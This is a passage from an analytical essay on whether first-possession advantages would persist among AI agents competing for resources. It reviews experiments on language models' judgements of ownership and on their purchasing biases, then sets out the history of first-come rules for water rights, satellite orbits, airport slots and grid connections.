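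Davies had expected this result from his work on butterflies, because a bird that has had time to learn where things are in a territory values it more and fights harder for it. Sunlight moves across the forest floor, so a butterfly has no fixed place to learn. An agent working on a cluster is more like the bird, so an early mover's claim could begin as an accident of timing and become a real advantage. Latecomers could benefit in the same way. In Krebs's results the newer pair gained as time passed, so if an incumbent loses a site for long enough, its replacement may become the stronger side.

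## Experiments with AI agents: first claims, first offers and new conventions

Most current AI agents run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Much of that writing concerns who owns what, so an agent may already lean towards one possession rule before its first contest. The agents in the simulations, by contrast, could draw only on their own past contests.

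### Whom language models regard as the owner

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short property disputes and gave them to 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models, ranging from GPT-4o mini (2024) to several models from 2026. For each dispute, respondents divided 100 points among the claimants, with more points for a stronger claim.

Overall, the models' answers resembled people's about as much as people's answers resembled one another. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the average similarity was 0.698 between a person and a model, 0.700 between two people, and 0.829 between two models. Models also split ownership more evenly than people did. On a measure that runs from 0 (one claimant gets all the points) to 1 (every claimant gets the same), models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51.

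One dispute comes close to a pure test of first possession. Person A digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before A can pick it up. Person B, who knows nothing of this, finds it nearby and takes it. People agreed with one another, typically giving B all 100 points. The models split into two groups, one typically giving B 40 points and the other 70.

The case resembles Hume's example of a hare that one man chases to exhaustion and a stranger then seizes. People applied the first-possession rule strictly, since B was the first to take hold of the amber. The models gave A credit for its effort, although A never possessed the amber. Applied to AI developers, that approach would extend an early mover's claim to things it had worked towards but never held, such as a data-centre site it had surveyed but not yet leased.

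Disagreement between the two groups of models could also cause fights. Suppose the developer that surveyed the site uses a model from the group that favours A, and the developer that then leases it uses a model from the group that favours B. Each agent will treat its own claim as the better one. Maynard Smith and Parker blamed this kind of error for the return of fighting. Here the error would come from the choice of model, even though neither side lacked information.

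#### Long possession and recognition by others

In another dispute, A inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents. B thinks the cottage is abandoned, moves in, lives there for many years and pays for repairs, and the neighbours come to regard B as the owner. People typically gave A 89 out of 100 points, while the models typically gave A 45.

Xiao and colleagues also compared disputes in which others acknowledged the later holder as the owner with disputes in which they did not. When others did, the models allocated an average of 16.4 points more to the later holder, while people allocated 3.6 points less. The disputes also differed in other details, so recognition may not explain the whole gap.

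The cottage result by itself is weak evidence that models favor whoever is in possession. Models split most things more evenly than people do, which would raise any squatter's share even if they gave possession no weight. This habit should also make models respond less to the details of a case, as they did in disputes between the owner of a material and the person who made something out of it. When the material changed from grass to gold, the maker's share fell by 43 points among people and by 21 among models. But a habit of splitting can't easily explain why recognition moved the models a long way, while it moved people only slightly and in the opposite direction.

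If this carries over to disputes between agents, it helps an early mover that keeps its resource. Hume thought long possession should give title once the origins of a claim had become obscure. The models went further than the people did, giving weight to long possession even where the original owner still had the papers. They would be less likely to side with an early mover that lost a resource and returned years later to reclaim it. Young children, who return the ball to the boy who had it first, would be much more likely to side with that claimant.

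The dispute most like one over a digital resource concerns a phone number that passed by mistake from one user to another. People split into three groups, which gave the original user 0, 50 and 100 points. The models agreed on 25 points for the original user and 60 for the later one, who had come to rely on the number.

All of these answers concern other parties' property, and Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the same judgements guide what the models do. An answer of 45 to 55 also gives agents little guidance when they compete for a block of computing time that only one job can use. If each agent credits the other with nearly half a claim, they still have to decide whose job runs. They might draw lots, or the current holder might keep the block.

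### Buyers' agents that take the first offer

Agents reward being early more clearly when they shop. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace*, in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants and building contractors. A buying agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives proposals with prices and pays for one of them. The buyer decides which claimant gets the order, much as a cloud provider's agent might decide whose job to run, so the claimants don't fight or yield to each other.

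When three identical businesses differed only in their place in the search results, the larger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose each of them about equally often. But buying agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time across models. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never waited for a second proposal.

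Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell. But if the competing proposals are equally good, a buyer loses nothing by taking the first one, and the result shows only that agents stop looking early. Another of their experiments suggests that stopping early does leave customers worse off. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more poor matches, and that agents then accept a poor match because it answers first.

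A seller that always answers first would win most of the orders, but its lead depends only on speed. As in the small model of role persistence, a latecomer with the same speed would do equally well, because earlier wins give no advantage on the next order. The lead would become self-reinforcing if the winner spent its revenue on faster systems. The experiment could not show this, because neither the agents nor the market changed in response to earlier orders.

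#### Whether newer models do the same

The models in *Magentic Marketplace* are now at least about a year old. Kireyev's (2026) *PriceBench* was a partial retest that asked 28 language models, including the GPT-5.4 family, to choose between real New York hotels. Each pair of hotels appeared twice, once in each order, so a model whose choices depended only on the hotels would pick the first-listed one half the time.

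Five models picked the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time, regardless of the hotels' features. All five were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, but some weaker models of similar size did not do this. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, although two of them barely reacted to price and one still chose the first-listed hotel 81% of the time. More capable models were more consistent, but their preferences differed. From the same listings, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

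So list position mostly affects small models. That agrees with the result for search results in *Magentic Marketplace*, but it doesn't address the larger effect, the advantage of arriving first. Kireyev's models saw all the hotels at once, whereas a proposal that arrives first can win before the others exist. An experiment on newer models would have to deliver the offers one at a time, make a later one better, and record how often the agent waits.

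### Well-known names as a tie-breaker

A company that has been in a market for years usually has a name that appears in language models' training data. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, measured how much this helps. They offered three models a set of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

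Chu and Hou then gave one invented brand a slight edge on a single feature. The invented brand had won 4% to 6% of the time when specifications were identical, and it won 64% to 80% of the time with the smallest advantage they tested. They estimate that an extra 0.075 of a star in the average rating, or a price about 7% lower, would make the odds even. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

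The famous name therefore works like the irrelevant cues that Maynard Smith and Parker studied, which settle a contest when the two sides are otherwise equal. A real difference between the offers usually overrides it. However, the incumbent here is a well-known brand, and the experiment did not vary who arrived first or who held anything.

The equal starting point also favors newcomers more than a real market would. Chu and Hou gave the invented brands as many reviews as the famous one, but a real newcomer has none. In the trials where they varied reviews, a brand needed about 1.6 times as many as its famous rival to have an even chance. Early movers have had time to gather reviews, so a latecomer with an equally good product will often have worse specifications on paper.

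A tactic that helps one newcomer can also stop working when all of them use it. When one invented brand added fabricated clinical evidence to its description, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands did so, the real brand's share recovered to 94%, because the claims no longer set any of them apart and the models went back to recommending the familiar name.

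### A market where early favourites lost ground

Each shopping experiment covered one purchase. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, followed a simulated freight market for 30 days, long enough for an early favourite to pull ahead or fall back. Fifty agents running on commercial language models each had one load to send every day, and 20 trucking companies competed for the loads. Each agent saw every company's price, customer rating and capacity, and ranked its top three. The load went to the agent's highest-ranked choice that still had room.

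The trucking companies started with unequal numbers of reviews. In one market, a few had as many as 180 and four had none. Companies gained more reviews only by carrying loads, which raised the usual worry about reputation, that customers avoid newcomers without reviews and so keep them from getting any.

On the first day, the top three companies received 79% of the agents' first choices on average, and the favourite alone received up to 37 of the 50. In a given market, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. The agents did not need to watch one another to converge, because they had similar preferences from the start.

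The concentration fell, and the top three's share settled at about 42%, against 18% if agents had chosen at random. In one run the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the maximum within 13 days. Loads it turned away went to cheaper companies with few or no reviews. One of these satisfied customers on 90% of its loads, but its displayed score started at 0.25, based on four early reviews, and was 0.84 after 81 loads.

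To test whether rising prices caused this, Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond much more slowly. The favourite's share fell more slowly but ended up about the same, at 15% to 17%. Most of the decline came from the limit on how much each company could carry, which forced agents to try another company. The adjustment left shippers worse off, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gain from each load halved.

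Some markets still stayed concentrated. Across repeated runs, the top three companies' final share ranged from about 31% to 69%. In one of the locked-in markets, the favourite took 58% to 68% of first choices from three of the five kinds of shipper, and four companies ended the month with none. Most of the variation came from which companies were in the market. Replacing customer ratings with each company's true reliability did not detectably change how concentrated the market became.

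Showing agents how much room each company had left worked much better. The top three companies' final share fell from 46% to 29%, and shippers' average gain rose from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. Mixing models from different developers had no clear effect, which is unsurprising given that the models all prefer the same company.

An early mover in AI would probably do better than these favourites. The trucking companies had a fixed capacity for the whole month, so the favourite could not use its first week's income to buy more trucks. Newcomers got their start from customers the favourite could not serve, so they depended on it staying the same size. A developer that sells access to its model also runs short of capacity when demand is high, and loses some customers to rivals. But it can spend its income on more chips and so turn fewer customers away.

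### Whether agents can settle on a convention by themselves

In the market experiments, each agent had its own preferences and nobody needed to agree on a rule. A first-possession rule is a convention, so it also matters whether language-model agents can develop a common pattern of behaviour without direction. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025).

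Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in a critical reply titled *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, describe the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. Two agents meet at random, and each picks one option from a list, such as the letters F and J. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same option and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees its own past rounds and score. Agents running on four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5) ended up agreeing on one option across the population. Ashery and colleagues also changed the wording and replaced the letters with numbers and nonsense words, to check that the agreement did not come from a preference for particular letters.

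Agreeing on a letter in this game is much easier than settling a contest over a block of computing time. All the agents gain the same whichever letter they choose, so none has a reason to resist. In the contest, a first-possession rule gives the holder 2 and the challenger 0, and the opposite rule would swap these payoffs. Agents that can agree on a letter might still fail to agree on who yields, particularly if the same agents always have to yield.

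#### The training-data objection

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that the agents worked anything out, partly because of the simulation code. They report that it contains a rule from the classic version of the game, in which players who match discard every other word from their lists. This rule itself makes the next match more likely, so it is no surprise that agents repeat whatever last succeeded.

Their broader objection is that the models' training data probably includes decades of research on this game. An agent that recognises the game could repeat the known outcome without any convention having emerged. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, but fewer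 predicted that the whole population would converge.

Ashery and colleagues had already answered part of this by pointing out that all the options give the same reward, so even a player that understood the game perfectly would have no best choice before play began. Agreement on a particular letter has to come from the agents' interactions.

That answer seems right about which letter wins, and an independent result supports it. In a later experiment with ten letters, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) prompted a model for its choice 2,000 times with no history, and it chose the letters about equally often. But the answer does not address the other half of the objection, that the models may have learned in training that players should repeat a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg's own test also has a gap, because a model that can name the game when asked about theories may not use that knowledge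 when it plays.

The objection applies differently to possession, because training data gives agents no reason to prefer F to J, but human writing is full of reasons why the person who had something first should keep it. If a group of agents let holders keep their blocks, a researcher could not tell whether they had learned to do so from damaging fights or already had the rule from training. This hardly matters for predicting what deployed agents will do in familiar disputes, since they will have had the same training, but it does matter for unfamiliar ones. Agents that learned the rule from fights should apply it to anything worth fighting over, while agents that repeat what they have read may not recognize a slot in a message queue as property.

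### Conventions that stay local

Ashery and colleagues let any agent meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in a network where each could meet only three neighbours. They compared eight networks and let agents remember their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings, or about 200 for each agent. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

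In networks where any two agents were only a few links apart, longer memories slowed the agents down, presumably because they still remembered letters that others had abandoned. In networks made up of tight clusters with few links between them, longer memories helped agents settle faster, but different parts of the network settled on different letters. Agents on the links between clusters did worse than the rest because their neighbours followed different conventions.

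If two cloud marketplaces had opposite possession rules, a broker working in both would likewise misjudge its contests more often than anyone else. An early mover would keep its advantage in one marketplace but have none in the other, even if every agent ran on the same model.

### How large a group it takes to overturn a convention

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with simple learning rules. The best fit was fictitious play, in which an agent picks the best reply to what its recent partners did, much as in the simulation by Axtell and colleagues. This rule can be used to estimate how a committed minority, a group that always follows a rival convention, could convert everyone else. The calculation below is an illustration, not an experimental result.

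Suppose that in a large population everyone has been choosing F, and a share f of the agents starts to choose J every time. The others choose whichever letter most of their remembered partners chose, and toss a coin if there is a tie. Let q be the share of all choices that are currently J, and g(q) the chance that an ordinary agent remembers mostly J. The share of J then moves towards

f + (1 − f) × g(q)

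J takes over if this exceeds q for every q below 1. With three remembered partners, g(q) is 3q² − 2q³. The hardest point to pass is q = 1/4, where f must be more than 1/9.

| Partners each agent remembers | Committed share needed to convert the rest |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any share, given enough time |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 22% |

Below the threshold, a few ordinary agents happen to meet many committed ones and switch for a while, but too few switch to convince the others. In a small population, a smaller committed group can change the convention by chance. Longer memories make the existing convention harder to overturn, as they did with accidental errors.

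The same arithmetic applies to possession when V = 2 and C = 4, because an agent then changes its behaviour once more than half of the opponents it remembers have acted against the existing rule. A committed group that wants to replace "holder keeps" with "newcomer takes" can have its members fight as challengers and hand over their blocks as holders. If members hold blocks as often as they seek them, both ordinary holders and ordinary challengers meet the new behaviour, and with memories of ten contests the group again needs about 22% of the population.

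Members of a group that never holds anything can fight but have no blocks to hand over, so ordinary challengers start to fight only after ordinary holders have begun to give way. If agents remember ten contests, about 36% of all challengers would have to be committed to fighting to end the rule. Latecomers who have never been holders therefore need a larger movement to end the rule than agents who take turns in both roles, although they have more reason to want it gone.

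A challenger committed to fighting also loses 1 each time a holder stands firm, whereas it would lose nothing by yielding. One operator with a large fleet could organise this commitment far more easily than many independent start-ups.

### What a direct test would have to measure

None of these experiments lets agents keep a contested resource from one contest to the next. They show how models judge claims, whom they buy from and whether they can agree on a letter. Finding out what happens to a first holder among AI agents requires a different kind of experiment.

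In the basic design, many pairs of agents compete every night, each pair for one block of computing time. A challenger may yield or dispute the reservation, and a dispute leaves the block idle and both agents worse off. One reservation in ten lapses each night. The researchers choose the first holders by lot, as the Sydney experimenters did with cards, so that no holder is stronger or more eager than its challenger at the start.

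The share of challengers that yield would show whether agents follow a first-possession rule, and the share of blocks that the original holders still have after t nights would show whether their advantage lasts. If having held a block doesn't help an agent reclaim it once it comes free, half of the original holders' edge should disappear after about 7 nights. If the last holder recaptures a free block nine times in ten, this should take about 34 nights. A half-life near 7 nights would mean that the rule can persist without locking in the early movers, and a much longer one would mean that holding a block helps an agent get it back.

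Some pairs should begin with a log in which newcomers always took the block. If their agents gradually return to letting holders keep it, the cause could be their training or the cost of moving data each night. Researchers could separate the two by making moves free in half of the pairs. Describing the resource in unfamiliar terms, with no mention of ownership or reservations, would show how much of the behaviour depends on the agents recognising a property dispute.

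The test should also vary how much the challengers have to lose. Grafen argues that challengers stop yielding when they have no prospects left to protect. A researcher could tell some agents that their client will close unless it gets a block this week, and see whether they fight. Models that yield when little is at stake may not yield under that threat.

Observing that challengers yield would still not show why they do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that the same pattern of behaviour can come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation, and that how well it holds up depends on which of these produced it. They had 12 agents, running on small models, contribute to common funds in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round they privately asked every agent what others typically gave and what an agent ought to give. When they disrupted the groups,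 the agents' stated expectations recovered sooner than their contributions.

The same two questions would be useful in a test of possession. A challenger that yields because it expects the holder to fight will stop yielding as soon as it expects to lose little by fighting. One that yields because it thinks the holder ought to keep the block may go on yielding even to a holder that could not defend itself, which would suit an early mover much better. But in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, merely asking the questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 points out of 10, depending on the model, so researchers would have to leave some of the pairs unquestioned for comparison.

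## The record of real first-come rules: water, orbits, airport slots and grid connections

Governments have applied first-possession rules to valuable resources for more than a century, long enough to see whether early holders kept their lead. Examples include the rules for river water in the western United States, satellite orbits, airport slots and connections to the electricity grid. Such rules prevent fights over resources that someone already holds, but rivals must first compete to claim them, which can be expensive.

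### What it costs to be first

Suppose a resource is worth 100 and ten equally capable rivals want it. Each spends money to get it first and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. If each spends 6, each expects a profit of 4, so it makes sense to spend a little more. Spending stops rising once each spends 10, when together they are spending 100 to win a prize of 100. The winner gains 90 and the nine losers each lose 10. Someone who looked only at the winner would see a large reward for being early, although competing was worth nothing on average.

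Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, studied how the law can avoid this waste. His model, restated in Lueck and Miceli's *Property Law* (2004), concerns a resource that becomes more valuable with time. Suppose a plot of land would earn its owner 1 this year and 3% more each year after that, the interest rate is 5%, and fencing the land costs 100. A claimant with no rivals would wait about 54 years, until the land earned 5 a year, enough to cover the interest on the fence. The land would then be worth 250, or 150 after paying for the fence. Equal rivals cannot wait that long, because each tries to fence the land just before the others. One of them does so after about 23 years, when the land is worth only the 100 that the fence costs, so the claimant gains nothing.

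A rival that can build the fence for 80 moves just before that date and keeps 20, the value of its cost advantage. If the rivals know each other's costs, the others may not race, since only the one with the lowest cost can expect to gain. But the advantage disappears if the others can buy the same fencing equipment. The early mover therefore profits most from a first-come rule if it was already ahead for a reason that rivals cannot copy.

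Allen (2020), in *Right on Time*, is more pessimistic. He argues that every first-come allocation uses up the full value at the margin, whether it takes six minutes or ten years, though he acknowledges Lueck's exception for rivals with different costs. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, thinks the attractions of first possession are illusory, because any rule that ranks claimants on one scale would also pick a single owner. Ranking them by the spelling of their names, for example, would do so without a race.

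Settlers in Oklahoma raced for land that the government opened on set dates. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses over 73,000 claims from five rushes and one lottery. It finds that racers went faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, which implies that racing used up some of the land's value. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, by contrast, concludes that a rush to claim western water did not have to waste value. Nobody knew in advance where the best places to divert a river were, and each new claim revealed something about the river but left fewer good sites, so claimants had reasons both to wait and to hurry.

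How long the winner's lead lasts depends on what a claim covers. Lueck distinguishes a claim to a whole stock from a claim to a single unit taken from it. A hunter who owns only the bison he has killed has no advantage in the next hunt, while someone who owned the herd would keep an advantage for as long as the herd lived. In some places, landowners own whatever groundwater they pump, and in others the first user gets a permanent right to a fixed amount each year. The four rules below mostly resemble the permanent right, since being first once gives the holder something every year or season.

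### Water: the oldest claim drinks first

Under the prior appropriation system, the first person to divert water from a river for a beneficial use, such as irrigation, may keep taking that amount every year. Later users take from what is left, in the order they began. In a dry year the newest users lose their water first, and the earliest may get their full amount while others get none.

Early farmers and their successors gained from this. *Irrigation, risk aversion, and water right priority under water supply uncertainty* simulates farms in eastern Idaho and finds that holders of senior rights irrigate six times as large a share of their land as holders of junior rights, because farmers who may lose their water in August plant less in April. The expected difference in net revenue reaches $55,800 per farm per year. These figures come from a model of farmers' decisions, not from measured incomes.

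The advantage of an early claim can outlast its original reason. *The Relationship between Priority and Value* compares irrigation rights that holders have moved to new locations with rights that stayed in place. Among the rights that stayed, seniority does not match the land's potential profitability well, so the best water rights often serve ordinary fields. Among the rights that moved, the senior ones went from less valuable to more valuable farm uses.

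Trading therefore corrects some of the misallocation, but it does not remove the first mover's advantage. Allen illustrates this with a patent that George Selden obtained before Henry Ford, who valued it more. If bargaining is easy, Ford ends up using the patent regardless of who got it first, but he has to pay Selden for it. Similarly, a latecomer farm that buys senior water can grow the same crops as an early one, but it has to pay for water rights that the early farm got for free.

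#### Using the water or losing it

The holder of a western water right has to keep using it. Every ten years, Colorado's state engineer lists the rights that appear to be out of use. According to KUNC's *When It Comes To Water Rights* (2020), the 2010 list began with more than 2,700 rights, and after appeals the state declared about 2,200 of them abandoned.

Few holders lose a water right by accident, because abandonment requires an intention to give the right up. A court can presume that intention after ten years without use, but the Colorado Cattlemen's Association's *Protect your Water Rights from Abandonment* (2020) lists ways to rebut the presumption, including repairs to a ditch, a lease, or even an attempt to sell. A holder with a lawyer can therefore keep an unused right for a long time.

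The rule also encourages waste. A farmer who replaces alfalfa with a crop that needs less water may lose part of the right, so it can be safer to keep flooding the field. In 2020 Jeni Arndt, a Colorado legislator, proposed protecting farmers in approved conservation programmes from this loss, but she withdrew the bill after farm groups and others raised concerns.

The oldest rights on Colorado's Western Slope escaped even this weak form of expiry. In 2010 and again in 2020, the state engineer told his staff to leave them off the list, which Water News Network's *Colorado's Oldest Water Rights get Extra Protection from State Engineer* says protected hundreds of rights that nobody was using. The state wanted to keep the old claims on paper in case of a legal fight with the states downstream. KUNC reports that the exemption covered rights from before 1929, while Water Education Colorado gives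 the cut-off as 1922, the year seven states agreed to divide the Colorado River.

#### When the river shrank

The clearest latecomer on the Colorado River is the Central Arizona Project, the 336-mile canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson. Congress authorised it in 1968 and gave California's water priority over the canal's in a shortage. According to Texas Public Radio's *Arizona's lifeline to the Colorado River is drying up* (2026), the canal's planners warned at the time that its flows would fall. They hoped to bring in water from elsewhere, perhaps the Columbia River, but this never happened. The canal now faces a possible cut of 47%.

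In August 2026, after the seven states failed to agree on how to share the shortage, the federal government issued its own plan. Riquelmy, in *Three Colorado River states agree to massive water cuts*, reports yearly reductions of 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. (An acre-foot supplies about two households for a year.) These cuts are about 27%, 10% and 17% of the states' basic entitlements, respectively.

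Seniority still protects California from Colorado River cuts, but no longer completely. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal government mandates lower basin water cuts in new proposal* reports that Arizona would have taken the largest share of the cuts under nearly every option the government considered, and that the three states' proposal spread them more evenly. KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) explains that the states made that offer to avoid deeper cuts the government could have imposed. The four states upstream face no mandatory federal cuts under the plan. In October the canal's operator joined a lawsuit by Nevada water agencies against the plan. Arizona Daily Star's *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* quotes the operator's manager as saying that officials had told her they could reduce its supply "possibly to zero".

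Courts can also change who counts as first. In 1908 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped companies from taking river water intended for an Indian reservation. Courts now date such a right from the creation of the reservation, even if the tribe had not yet used the water. This put tribes ahead of farmers who had thought their own rights were senior.

### Orbits: filing first with the International Telecommunication Union

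A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above one spot. Satellites that use the same frequencies and serve the same region often need to be two degrees or more apart to avoid interference. Governments file their satellite plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that keeps the register, and those that file later have to design their systems around earlier filings.

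The countries with rockets and money benefited early, along with Intelsat, the international consortium that ran most early communications satellites. Lueck and Miceli mention these orbits as a recent example of first possession. A satellite wears out after about fifteen years, but its operator can replace it at the same position, so in practice a claim can last for decades. Since the 1970s, the ITU's member states have declared in resolutions that registration gives no country permanent priority, but operators have continued to renew their claims.

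Latecomers objected to the first-come rule for satellite orbits. In 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and several other equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Other states rejected the claim because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate any part of space. Latecomers had more success at conferences in 1985 and 1988, where members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) agreed to reserve at least one orbital position and a block of frequencies for each member state, whether or not it was ready to use them. But the plan covered frequency bands that were still mostly empty. In the busy bands, first-come filing continued and early operators kept their positions.

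Filing first can also help a small latecomer. In the late 1980s Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions. Intelsat objected, and Tonga settled for about six, which it set out to lease to foreign operators. Other governments filed for satellites they had no firm plans to build, partly because a filing cost little. In 1997 the ITU's members began requiring details such as the manufacturer and launch provider, and the agency later began charging processing fees. A filing now lapses if no satellite is in use after seven years.

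Large fleets in low orbit brought the problem back, because a company could protect a filing for thousands of satellites by launching one. In 2019 members adopted a rule that requires an operator to launch 10% of its fleet within two years after the seven-year period, half within five years and all within seven. If it misses a deadline, its claim shrinks in proportion to what it has launched. Rwanda still filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021. The rule gives such an operator nine years to launch the first tenth of its fleet.

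### Airport slots: keeping a place by flying

At crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a particular time. In Europe and most other places outside the United States, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps it for the same season the following year. Returned slots go into a pool, and European rules offer half of the pool to new entrants first.

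At a full airport the pool holds few slots, because incumbents rarely return valuable ones. The entrant rule also stops helping an airline while it is still small. An airline has usually counted as a new entrant only if it would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day, which allows at most two return flights. An incumbent with forty flights can offer business travellers a choice of departures that the entrant cannot match.

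Most slots never reach the pool, so airlines buy them from each other where the rules allow it. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair of slots at Heathrow. Slots were less scarce at Gatwick, where easyJet, already the largest airline, bought 25 pairs from Flybe for about £20 million in 2013. A latecomer with money can therefore buy its way in, at a price that depends on how full the airport is.

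Trading had a different effect in the United States. From 1986, the government allowed airlines to buy and sell slots at four congested airports, after giving most existing slots to the airlines already using them. A 1996 review by the US General Accounting Office found that the share of slots held by American and United at Chicago O'Hare had risen from about two thirds to nearly 90% in ten years. The established airlines were often the highest bidders, because a slot is worth more to an airline that can fill the plane with its own connecting passengers. Holding some slots therefore made it easier to get more, an effect that the first-possession rule does not produce by itself.

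New airlines mostly got into these airports through a regulator's decision. JetBlue started at New York's Kennedy airport after the Department of Transportation exempted up to 75 of its daily flights from the slot limits in 1999. When American merged with US Airways in 2013, the Justice Department made the two airlines give up 104 slots at Washington's National airport, and low-cost airlines took over those slots.

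#### How much an airline will lose to keep a slot

The 80% threshold removes an incumbent only if it would lose more money by flying than the slot is worth. At an interest rate of 5%, holding the $75 million Heathrow pair is worth $3.75 million a year, and an airline has to fly about 292 days a year to keep it. The airline would therefore rather lose up to about $12,800 on each of those days than give the pair up, so an entrant that could make a modest profit at that time would not get the slots.

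In 2020, regulators suspended the rule that airlines must use 80% of their airport slots to keep them. They brought the requirement back in steps and restored the 80% level in 2023. In the winter of 2021–22, when European airlines had to use only half of their slots, Lufthansa said it would run about 18,000 unneeded flights to keep its slots. Both the rule and the waiver protected incumbents, since they could keep their slots by running unneeded flights under the rule and without flying under the waiver.

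### Grid connections: from first in line to first ready

The developer of a new power plant in the United States has to ask the local grid operator for a connection. From 2003, under a rule from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), operators studied requests in the order they arrived. Early developers could use spare capacity on existing lines, while later ones might have to pay for a new substation. A place in line was therefore valuable, and entering the line cost as little as $10,000.

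As Lueck's model predicts, developers filed early for anything that might turn out to be valuable. Some filed for several sites, planning to build only on the one with the cheapest connection. When they withdrew the others, the operator had to redo its studies for everybody behind them, since the cost of new equipment now fell on fewer projects. By the end of 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 2,600 gigawatts of projects were waiting, roughly twice the capacity of all existing US power plants. Only about one seventh of the capacity that had joined the queues between 2000 and 2018 was operating.

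In July 2023 FERC issued Order No. 2023, which replaced first-come, first-served with first-ready, first-served for grid connection requests. Grid operators now study projects in groups, and the projects in a group have equal priority and share the cost of upgrades. A developer has to show that it controls nearly all of its site when it applies. For a plant of 200 megawatts or more, it also needs a study deposit of $250,000 and a further deposit of $500,000. A developer that withdraws late can owe a penalty.

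The order mainly changes what counts as being first. Lueck and Miceli describe a similar choice among nineteenth-century whalers. For most whales, a crew owned the whale only while it was attached to the crew's harpoon. For the aggressive sperm whale, the first crew to land a harpoon had the claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. FERC moved in the opposite direction, from a rule that rewarded the first request to one that requires a developer to have firm control of its project.

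An early place in the queue had value only until the plant connected or the developer gave up, but a completed connection lasts much longer. In many regions, the owner of a retiring plant can build a new one at the same site and use the old connection without returning to the back of the queue. Order No. 2023 did not change this arrangement, and it gave developers with advanced requests a separate transition process. Under the order, earlier groups of requests still go before later ones.

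#### Data centres join the line

Order No. 2023 covers power plants. Data centres, which AI companies are building at the scale of power stations, wait in separate queues under utility and state rules, and many of those queues were first-come. By late 2025, requests to connect large users in Texas exceeded 200 gigawatts, most of them for data centres, while the state's record demand was about 85.5 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places for one data centre.

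Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes large electricity users pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, prove that they control a site and disclose duplicate requests. In 2026 its grid operator began work on studying requests in batches instead of one at a time. AEP Ohio, a utility around Columbus, went further and required new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Its list of requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, so more than half of the requested capacity had depended on requests being almost free to hold.

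Regulators have also let some projects go ahead of others. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, admitted 51 power projects to a round of studies already under way because it expected them to help prevent shortages, while other developers waited for the next round. That October, the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider federal rules for users above 20 megawatts, with faster treatment for those that agree to cut demand when power is short. In December FERC ordered PJM to write terms for data centres that connect beside a power plant. A developer's place in line may soon depend as much on its flexibility as on when it applied.

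### Why some early leads lasted

All four systems have some form of use-it-or-lose-it rule, yet early holders kept their advantage. The small model of role persistence helps explain why. In that model, a resource came free with the same probability d in every period, whatever its holder did. Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, the holder controls d. An airline that flies its slots or a farmer who irrigates every summer keeps d close to zero and can hold the resource indefinitely. The rule removes only holders who were not using the resource, such as the owner of a dry ditch or a government that reserved an orbit for a satellite it never launched.

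A fixed-term lease would be different because it would end even for active holders. None of the four systems uses such leases for established holders, although AI agents could use them for computing time.
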